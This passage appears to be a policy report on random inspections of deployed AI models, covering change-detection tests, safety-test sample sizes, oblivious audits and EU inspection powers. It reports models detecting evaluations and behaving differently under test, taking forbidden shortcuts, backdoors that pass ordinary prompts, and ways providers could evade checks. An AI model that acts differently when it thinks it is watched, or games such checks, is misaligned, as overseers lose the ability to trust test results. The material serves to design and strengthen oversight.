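The provider cannot predict the checks without the secret number. The scheduler cannot favour anyone, because it had to choose the number before the lottery. Nights and weekends get their fair share of checks because the schedule covers every hour of the year. Since the schedule has a constant rate, last month's dates don't help anyone predict next month's, and a stolen number exposes one month at most. The scheduler could still refuse to publish a number that would embarrass it, so it should leave a sealed copy with a third party at the start.

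Staff can leak the date of a check even if it was chosen at random. Sanborn and Lu report that experts at a 1991 IAEA meeting on random inspections listed the confidentiality of planning as a practical problem, along with the effect on inspectors' morale. An AI inspectorate could also reveal an upcoming check by opening new accounts, buying extra credit or cancelling staff leave just before it. It should do these things at a steady rate all year, and automate as much of the check as it can.

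### Which events should trigger an extra check

Random timing ignores information that the inspector already has, such as user complaints like those about the sycophantic GPT-4o. An inspectorate should therefore keep money aside for extra checks and publish the kinds of event that lead to one:

- **A burst of similar complaints from users.** The inspector should test for the reported behaviour on the same day, before the provider has time to withdraw the version.
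- **A sign that the live service differs from the declared version.** If the log contains no matching entry, the inspector should collect more answers immediately, because the provider may soon undo the change.
- **A log entry for a large change.** The provider will expect this check, so the inspector should make it at a random moment within the following two weeks.
- **A failed check.** Once repeated tests have ruled out a false alarm, the inspector can raise the average rate from 12 checks a year to 52 for the next six months. That increases the chance of catching a five-day violation from 15% to 51%.
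- **A fault that the provider reports itself.** A check would only confirm what the provider has admitted, so the inspector should save it until the provider says that it has repaired the fault.

Burnat and Davidson's simulation shows why triggers cannot replace random checks. One policy switched to auditing every round after a suspicious gap. When a company exaggerated constantly, this policy halved the unaudited exaggeration compared with audits every third round. But when a company behaved well in rounds 4 and 8, no suspicious gap appeared, so no extra audits were triggered. The policy then did worse than auditing every third round because it started with fewer audits.

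Extra checks should come from a separate budget and should not change the random draw. Otherwise a provider could use up the year's checks by declaring a series of large but harmless changes. The inspectorate should also keep the two sets of results apart when it estimates how often providers break the rules, because it will find more violations in checks that follow a complaint than in random ones.

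## Testing the served model during a check

When the hour of a check arrives, the inspector has to find out whether the live service matches the declaration log and whether it is safe. Comparing the service with the log is cheap and testing its safety is expensive, so a check can run in two stages, with safety tests only where they are needed:

1. The inspector runs a change test on the live service, with the version in the log as the reference.
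2. If the answers match, the check ends there, unless a random draw has marked it for full testing. The draw might mark one check in four.
3. If the answers differ, the inspector repeats the change test on fresh answers to rule out a false alarm.
4. If the difference persists, or if the draw marked the check, the inspector runs safety tests.

The random draw is there because a change test cannot find a fault in a declared version. For example, if OpenAI had logged the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a change test would not have found the sycophancy.

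### What a change test compares

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token. At ordinary settings, the same model gives different answers to the same question, so a change test has to determine whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

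The reference answers can come from an archived copy of the declared version or from the live service at an earlier date. Earlier answers from the service are easier to collect, but comparing against them shows only whether the service has changed since then. If a provider had served an undeclared version from the first day, its answers would still match the earlier ones. Comparing against an archived copy would detect the undeclared version, which is another reason to require an archived copy.

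### Comparing the text of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole answers. They used 25 prompts, each of which asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each side. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the reference (A) and the live service (B) is then

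D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2 × S(A,B),

where S(A,B) is the average similarity between an answer from A and an answer from B to the same prompt. If A and B are the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To judge whether a particular D is too large to be chance, the inspector can shuffle the two sets together, split them at random many times and see how often a random split gives a distance as large.

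With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test caught a median of 77.4% of models altered by watermarking or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save money). It caught swaps of one model for another more easily, except when the two models were closely related. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single company, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

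Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests using only the text of answers did little better than chance at recognising quantised models. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, where the provider supplied them.

### Reading the probabilities

Some providers return each token along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These log probabilities are much more informative than the token alone, because a small change to a model may shift a probability from 0.62 to 0.60 without changing the chosen token.

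*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small test based on this. The inspector sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the top candidates (providers return between 5 and 20). The inspector does this ten times each for the reference and the live service, averages each candidate's log probability on each side, and takes the mean difference between the two sets of averages. The inspector then uses random reshuffling again to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

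A one-letter prompt works because most ways of altering a model change all its weights at once, so the effects reach even prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved the results by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, the same researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They made each version by further training on 1 to 512 examples, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.88 for a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.67 for the text comparison of Gao and colleagues. Tracking could also detect the removal of one weight in 1,024,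 whereas the text comparison became reliable only when half the weights were gone.

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 live endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Their threshold was very strict, so they probably missed small changes, and they had no independent record of what had actually changed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. A declaration log would have settled most of these cases in minutes.

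The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. Access can also shrink without warning. One afternoon in September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, although it still accepted them on its own API.

### Using prompts on which the model is undecided

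*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieved almost the same accuracy without log probabilities. Its method relies on finding prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0 a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it sometimes gives one of the two and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives one token consistently.

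The inspector finds border inputs by trial and error, sending many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one reply. About three-quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints in the study had at least one border input among the first 1,000 or 2,000 prompts. The inspector then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. Each later test uses five border inputs and collects three one-token answers to each.

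The arithmetic shows why one border input is not enough. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, so that each appears half the time. Three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%.

If an inspector took three matching answers to one border input as proof of a change, a quarter of tests on an unchanged model would raise a false alarm. Requiring three matching answers on each of the five border inputs lowers the rate to 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, as does requiring eleven matching answers to a single border input. These rates assume that the two tied tokens are equally likely, but real ties are often uneven. If one token appears 90% of the time, three answers from an unchanged model will agree 73% of the time, so the inspector should use the 50 reference answers to discard lopsided prompts.

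On an extended version of TinyChange, the 15-answer test reached an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the best rival that used only text at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. This is a rare case in which outside evidence confirms a change test's result.

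Border inputs are specific to a model, so the inspector has to search for new ones whenever the provider declares a new version. The test also does not work if the provider hides the model's first tokens, as happened with two reasoning models whose replies omitted their preliminary reasoning.

### Rerunning answers on the declared weights

An inspector with access to the declared weights can use a stricter method, described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A computer's "random" choices follow from a starting number, called the seed. If the provider and the inspector use the same seed, the declared model should pick nearly the same tokens on both machines. In the paper's experiments, over 98% of tokens matched. The inspector feeds the provider's answer into its own copy of the model and measures, at each token, how far the provider's choice scored below the copy's top choice.

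Comparing the served model's tokens with those the original would pick for the same seed detected quantisation to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output. Detecting subtler alterations took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. A provider serving a quantised model can defeat simpler measures by adjusting the temperature until the model's answers look as probable, on average, as those of the original. The comparison still detects the change, because the adjusted model picks the wrong tokens for the seed. If the provider will not share seeds, the inspector can ask its questions at temperature 0.

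No company will hand over its weights for this, but the inspector could do the rerun on the archived copy at the provider's premises. The table compares the tests.

| Test | What the inspector needs | Size of one test | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Ordinary answers | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Catches a median of 77% of quantised or watermarked models at a 5% false alarm rate; AUC 0.67 on TinyChange |
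| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 answers of one token | AUC 0.915 on TinyChange |
| Border inputs | Ordinary answers at temperature 0 | 15 answers of one token | AUC 0.9 on an extended TinyChange |
| Rerun on declared weights | The weights, and a shared seed or temperature 0 | 300 to 5,000 tokens | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation |

The earlier formulas require the test's sensitivity, which an AUC does not give. If the scores of changed and unchanged models followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 would mean a sensitivity of about 57% at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only about 10% at a rate of 0.1%. The real figures will differ because the benchmarks mix gross alterations with almost imperceptible ones. A designer needs to measure sensitivity at the false alarm rate the regime will use. All the controlled experiments also used models far smaller than the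 leading commercial ones.

### Harmless variation from hardware and batching

Even at temperature 0, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), repeated answers from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 had an average character-match score of 0.617, where 1 would mean identical answers.

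An inspector who only checked whether two answers were identical would therefore constantly raise false alarms. The change tests handle this in different ways. Log-probability tracking averages over repeated requests. In the live study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. Gao and colleagues treated two numerical precisions as acceptable and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. Border inputs even depend on the noise, because rounding and batching help make near-ties visible.

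Karvonen and colleagues studied the problem most directly. They ran the correct model on two types of chip, with the work divided among processors in different ways, and pooled the results to learn how much variation an honest provider might show. For one of their three models, pooling widened the tolerance enough to hide a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which the test had caught when both sides used the same equipment. They left one standard software package out of the pool because it differed from the others as much as a deliberate reduction in precision did. In their view, the user should decide whether a difference of that size counts as noise.

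Whoever writes the rules for spot-checks has to make that decision in advance. If the log entry names the chips and software, the inspector can calibrate its test on the same equipment and keep the tolerance narrow. If the provider moves to new equipment without logging it, both of Chauvin's tests may raise an alarm, because neither can distinguish a change of equipment from a change of model. The second-stage safety tests then keep an honest provider from being treated as if it had served a dangerous model.

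### The prompts matter more than the size of the change

*Trust from afar*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined how many queries it takes to recognise a model altered by fine-tuning, compression or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger). It found that the choice of prompts mattered more than the type of alteration. The backdoored model passed every test that used ordinary prompts, but a single query designed around the trigger exposed it. Another altered model could evade detection by prompts made of repeated tokens, but one mixed set of prompts exposed it.

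The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the number of queries they needed is a poor guide to how many a current system would need. But the finding about backdoors contradicts *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, which claims that putting an effective backdoor into a model's weights unavoidably changes its answers to ordinary prompts too. That paper's experiments did find a large change, with a character-match score of just 0.057 between the original and backdoored models. This shows that some backdoors change ordinary answers, but a single effective backdoor that doesn't is enough to refute the claim that all of them do. An inspector should therefore not rely on ordinary prompts to find backdoors.

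The choice of prompts matters even more for the parts of a served model that are not weights, because fine-tuning may affect replies to every prompt, while a filter affects them only where it acts. If a provider switches off the filter that blocks questions about weapons, the reply to "x" stays the same, because the filter never acted on "x". Similarly, a test without medical questions can't detect a routing rule that sends them to a cheaper model. A change test should therefore contain a few prompts for every component in the log entry, including questions that each filter ought to block and sessions that have been idle for an hour, as in the Claude Code bug.

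Two other papers offer further tests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) draws its prompts at audit time from an endless supply of rephrased everyday questions, so a provider cannot prepare for a fixed list. It needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. *AgentProv* (2026) is meant for models that act through software tools. It presents standard situations and compares how often the model picks each tool, which could reveal a change that a one-token answer does not show.

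A check must also send enough prompts to reach a fault that affects only some users. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Ten requests would have had about an 83% chance of reaching a fault of that size at least once, but one or two odd answers in ten may not change an average enough to raise an alarm.

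### How many prompts a safety test needs

A change test can work with a dozen one-token answers because it checks for any difference. A safety test checks for a particular kind of bad answer, so the number of prompts it needs depends on how rare that answer is.

Suppose the live service gives no bad answers to 300 test prompts. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.01, so the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of this type is below about 1%. The same formula gives the chance that a safety test sees a fault at least once:

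| Share of prompts that trigger the fault | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 300,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |

When a single bad answer is enough to prove a fault, these percentages are the test's sensitivity. A clean result from 300 prompts is therefore reassuring about common faults but nearly useless for ruling out rare ones. If 20 million users each asked one question a day, even a fault that one request in 100,000 triggers would affect about 200 people daily.

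Many models fail some safety prompts even in their approved version, and the inspector then has to show that the live service is worse. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 3% takes many more prompts than one might expect. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula for the number of prompts on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765,

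and a slightly more exact version gives about 770. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

The archive reduces the number of prompts an inspector needs to send to the live service. The inspector can test the archived copy of the declared version without time pressure, using tens of thousands of prompts, and learn its failure rate almost exactly. If that rate is 1%, the inspector can send about 340 prompts to the live service and raise an alarm at eight or more bad answers. This test would detect a rise to 3% about 80% of the time and would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

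These numbers hold only if every answer is graded correctly. If a grading program wrongly fails one good answer in 100, a perfectly safe model will get about three failures in 300 prompts. A human expert should therefore read every answer the program marks as bad before the inspector counts it.

### Stopping early when behaviour has shifted

A fixed sample wastes effort when the live service is obviously worse, since the first 50 answers may be enough to show it. But an inspector who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they seem significant will raise far too many false alarms. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that allows early stopping without the extra false alarms.

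The inspector sends each prompt to both the reference and the live service, and a program scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and before each pair of scores a small neural network, trained on the earlier pairs, bets on how the two will differ. After each pair,

new stake = old stake × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

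where b and b′ are the scores of the reference and the live service, φ is the network's bet and ε is a tolerance for small shifts. If behaviour has not changed by more than the tolerance, no way of betting can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An inspector who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the test runs. If each pair raised the stake by 10%, the alarm would come after 32 pairs. At 1% per pair it would take about 300.

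Richter and colleagues tried this test on three open models whose safety training they had gradually removed. With up to 2,000 samples, it detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer samples for versions with more of that training removed. False alarms stayed below 5%.

The tolerance lets a regulator ignore trivial shifts. The researchers set it by changing only a model's sampling settings, measuring how far its toxicity scores moved, and allowing no more variation than that. However, the test can detect only behaviour that a program can score. The researchers warn that deception is hard to measure from questions and answers alone, and that the test is not designed to detect backdoors.

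### Confirming an alarm on a fresh sample

Change tests are cheap enough to run every day between spot-checks, which makes false alarms a serious problem. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a daily test of an unchanged model gives

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year.

At the stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking one service daily produces 0.365 false alarms a year, or about one every three years. An inspectorate watching 100 services at that rate would still get a false alarm every ten days on average.

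True changes are much rarer than 18 a year. In their live study, Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that figure is close to the true rate, and the test catches every change, about 95% of alarms would be false at the 5% false-alarm rate and about 30% at the 0.1% rate.

An inspector can reduce false alarms by repeating the test whenever it raises an alarm. If two tests on separate answers each have a 5% false alarm rate, both will raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, so false alarms fall from 18 a year to about one. The repeats add about 18 tests a year. A third test would reduce the rate to one false alarm in 22 years.

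Requiring a second test to confirm the first also means missing some real changes. If each test has a sensitivity of 0.8, both will catch a change only 64% of the time. Making the second test larger than the first reduces this loss. If the second test has a sensitivity of 0.99, both will catch a change 79% of the time. Gao and colleagues repeated their test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half the results were positive. If a single test has a 5% false alarm rate and catches 77% of changes, this rule lowers the false alarm rate to about 1 in 16,000 and raises the sensitivity to almost 99%, but it requires ten times as many answers.

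This arithmetic requires the tests to fail independently. For the second test, the inspector should collect new answers from both the reference and the live service, because an unlucky reference sample would distort every test that used it. Tests can also fail together if their requests all reach one faulty server, so the new requests should go through different accounts and regions. They should go out within minutes, before the provider has time to undo the change. If the second test finds nothing, the inspector should keep both sets of answers, because a later log entry may show whether the first result was a brief change or a false alarm.

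### Why a large change may be safe and a tiny one dangerous

Change tests measure how much a model's answers have changed, which is only loosely related to how good the answers are. Gao and colleagues compared the size of each difference with the change in accuracy on a set of programming tasks and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39, meaning the size of the difference accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy). One Llama endpoint differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different model would have. Replacing an old model with a safer one will also produce a very large difference. Even a new rule that every answer should begin with a greeting would change the first token of every reply and produce a very strong result on most change tests.

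Dangerous changes can be much smaller. A backdoor that acts on one prompt in 100,000 alters almost nothing that ordinary users see. Chauvin and colleagues also found that LoRA, a popular, inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the full weights, was much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. After one training step on one small model, LoRA had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

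An inspector also can't reliably judge from a change's purpose whether it made the model less safe. When Richter and colleagues trained copies of one model on various routine tasks, the copy that became most toxic had learned to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A provider could have made that change in good faith and accurately logged it as routine training. The inspector should therefore run the same safety tests after every confirmed undeclared change, however small it looks, and reserve some of the random draws for changes the provider has declared routine.

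## Checking the service that ordinary users get

If a provider or a model can recognise an inspection, the result may not reflect ordinary service. Car regulators found a similar gap between diesel cars' emissions in tests and in ordinary driving, and they narrowed it by testing cars on the road.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators used to approve cars based on laboratory tests, in which a car drives through a fixed cycle on rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary traffic. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, city streets and hill roads in California. They compared the nitrogen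 oxides in the exhaust with the American limit. Two of the cars also went through the official test in California's laboratory.

| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times over on hill roads | No test |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. According to ICCT, illegal software kept the emission controls working during official tests and disabled them on the road. ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017) puts the number of affected Volkswagens in the United States at 590,000.

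CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports that the study cost only about $50,000 and used rental cars. The road tests revealed a discrepancy but did not explain it. The team tested the cars in spring 2013 and reported in May 2014. Volkswagen's engineers did not admit the truth to California's regulator until 3 September 2015, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre.

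Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. ICCT (2014) then combined data from 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Most of the data came from members of a European working group that was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval of new cars. From 2017, new models in the EU had to pass on the road as well as in the laboratory. The problem had spread well beyond one company. ICCT examined about 1,400 government tests run under controlled conditions, some of them on cars built to the latest standard but before the on-road requirement. It found that 77% of the tests on those cars exceeded its threshold for suspicious emissions.

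An inspector of AI models can copy the design of the Californian study by testing the same declared version twice, once openly and once as an ordinary customer. The test as an ordinary customer also needs varied conditions. Car B stayed within the limit on flat roads at a steady motorway speed, so it would have passed a test run only in those conditions.

### Four ways to see what users see

Inspectors should be wary of any channel built especially for them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Japanese regulators were misled by Meta's public ad archive because Meta had tidied up the results their searches would return. The paper also cites studies in which the data platforms gave researchers did not match what users saw.

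**Ordinary accounts held by third parties.** Consumer groups, universities and businesses that already use a service could send the inspector's questions from their own accounts. This lets the inspector test the complete served model without the provider's help. But the inspector has to trust the account holders to keep the check confidential and record the answers accurately. Consumer apps also lack the temperature setting and log probabilities that the most sensitive change tests need, so the inspector may have to compare a few hundred ordinary answers instead. A provider may also suspend an account used to send many dangerous questions, unless the law protects the account.

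**Several regions and products.** Suppose a provider offers five products in six regions, or 30 combinations, and serves an undeclared version in one combination for 30 days. An inspector who tests all 30 combinations in each of 12 random checks a year has a 64% chance of testing the affected one during those 30 days. If each check covers only five combinations, chosen at random, the chance falls to 15%. Testing more combinations also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 3% of checks covering all 30 combinations will raise at least one.

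Users could agree to give the inspector questions they have actually asked. These represent everyday use better than questions written by an expert, and they are suited to finding faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which appeared in everyday conversation. But people will hold back their most private conversations, and few volunteers will have asked for help with a weapon, so the inspector still needs its own questions for rare dangers. Conversations that involved web pages or software tools are also difficult to replay. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a model may detect a simulation even when it is built on real conversations. Users could avoid this problem by also donating the answers they received. The inspector would then put the same questions to the archived copy of the declared version and compare the two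 sets of answers, without testing the live service.

If the provider has committed to a record of its traffic, the inspector can draw old requests at random and rerun them on the declared version. Real users sent these requests before anyone drew the sample, so the provider could not tell which ones would be checked when it answered them. If 300 randomly drawn answers all came from the declared version, the inspector can be 95% confident that this version produced at least 99% of the recorded answers. The drawbacks are the cost of the recording equipment, the loss of privacy for people whose conversations the inspector opens, and the risk that the record is incomplete. A rerun also shows only whether the declared version gave the answer, not whether the answer was safe.

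Third-party accounts are the easiest of these to begin with, because they need neither new equipment nor the provider's cooperation.

### Oblivious audits

Sometimes the provider has to take part in a test, for example when the model has no public interface. Godinot and colleagues propose an *oblivious audit* for cases where a regulator can require this. The provider knows that an audit is taking place but does not learn which of its answers the auditor reads. The audit has three steps:

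1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of questions, called the candidate set.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of the questions and fetches only those answers, using private information retrieval. This technique lets someone read an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one.

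The auditor learns nothing about the remaining answers, which limits how much of its model the provider has to reveal.

The paper works through the mathematics for a program that answers yes or no, such as one that approves loans. The program passes if its rates of "yes" for two groups of people differ by no more than a limit, ε. Let d be the true difference. In an ordinary audit with n questions about the smaller group, a provider that wants to pass dishonestly must alter at least

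(d − ε) × n

answers. With 400 questions split equally between the groups and a difference one percentage point over the limit, that is only two. In an oblivious audit, the provider has to reduce the difference across the whole candidate set. If that set has N questions about the smaller group, and the provider accepts a chance δ of failing, the paper's formula gives

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N.

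For a candidate set of 2,000 questions and a 5% chance of failing, the number rises from 2 to 220. The square root is a safety margin, here 21 percentage points, which the provider needs because it cannot know which sample the auditor will draw. If the limit is smaller than the margin, the provider cannot guarantee a 95% chance of passing in this way.

To catch altered answers, the auditor includes control questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it has asked them through the public service. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detection for three datasets. When a program that predicts reoffending is audited for racial differences, 50 control questions would expose the provider 68% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90% in an oblivious one. With five, the figures are 11% and 21%. For a program that detects hate speech, where the smaller group made up only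 8% of the candidate set, even 50 control questions raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

These comparisons favor the method because they assume that the provider removes half the difference in the ordinary audit and all of it in the oblivious one. A provider willing to accept an even chance of passing could stop at the limit in both. It would then alter about the same share of answers in each, and the control questions would catch it no more often. The theorem gives a number of alterations that would be enough to pass, but does not prove that fewer would fail. Even so, a provider that stopped at the limit would fail about half its audits, a risk far above the 1 in 11 needed for deterrence in the earlier example.

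The retrieval takes little computation. One query takes about a millisecond on a database of 128 kilobytes and 3.6 seconds on one of 8 gigabytes. Most of the computation goes into answering the whole candidate set, which in the example has five times as many questions as the auditor reads. This would take more computation for a chatbot than for the small classifiers in the experiments. A chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the auditor would have to compare control answers statistically.

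The guarantees apply only if the candidate set resembles ordinary use and the provider usually cannot identify the control questions. The provider sees the whole candidate set, so the auditor still needs answers from ordinary accounts to establish that users get the same model.

### When the model treats the check as a test

A check can mislead even when the provider is honest, because the model may treat the questions as a test and answer differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases.

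The figures for 2026 are much higher. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in comparable real work. The test measured whether a model respects warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models stated in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated, according to Infobae.

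All six models did worse in the test than in real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, compared with 22.8% where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

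Anthropic examines its models' internal activity as well as their words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

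*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside experiment that added a line to a task saying the task was part of a benchmark. With the line added, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same kind of behavior in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

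Evaluation awareness can make a passed check much weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier safety test, the inspector sends 340 prompts and raises an alarm at eight bad answers, which detects a failure rate of 3% about 80% of the time. If the model treats 43% of the prompts as a test and never fails on those, the average failure rate in the check falls to 1.7%, and the chance of an alarm drops to 23%. If the model instead behaves worse in tests, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the same check could raise an alarm about a model that is safe in ordinary use.

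Change tests are less vulnerable, because the live service and the declared version should respond to a test the same way if they are the same model. The inspector can therefore trust a finding that the served model matches the declared version more than a finding that the model is safe.

For safety tests, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, recommends making tests resemble deployment and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Suppression requires access to the model's internal activity, so an inspector could try it only on the archived copy. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Opus 4.6, it found that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, in particular cooperation with harmful instructions, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*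 (2026) warns that a test environment one generation of models accepts as real may look artificial to the next. An inspectorate therefore has to budget for new tests with each generation.

### Models that the public cannot use

Ordinary accounts cannot reach a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's evaluations had missed these failures, and it paused access. An inspector who tested only the public service could not have found them. To cover internal models, an inspector needs them listed in the declaration log, and needs the right to test them on the provider's premises or to sample records of what they did.

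An inspector using ordinary accounts also can't test custom versions for businesses. A provider may give a large customer its own system prompt, extra training or looser filters. The inspector could choose customers at random from the log and test through their accounts, if they agree. If 10 of 500 custom versions were unsafe, testing 25 would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and a 90% chance would require testing 102.

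Some models are available only to selected customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls Fable 5 the company's most capable "general-access" model, which implies that it has others outside general access. The inspector could test such a model through an approved customer, but a confidential check is harder to arrange when there are few customers. An oblivious audit would suit this case better, with control answers taken from requests that approved customers had already made for their work.

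## Legal rights to inspect and penalties for a failed check

Anyone with an account can question a public chatbot, so inspectors need no special legal power for the simplest kind of spot-check. Inspectors do need legal power to open the declaration log, test an archived version, reach a model that only staff use, or make the provider act on a failure. As of December 2026, the European Union (EU) comes closest to having such powers, but no law appears to require random checks of deployed models.

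### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately from an AI system, such as ChatGPT itself. Whether an inspection can be a surprise depends on which one is inspected.

For models, the European Commission acts through its AI Office, which can begin by requesting documents and other information under Article 91 (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It must first consult a board of national representatives. Any request for access must then state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing, so the provider always knows that an evaluation is coming and roughly why.

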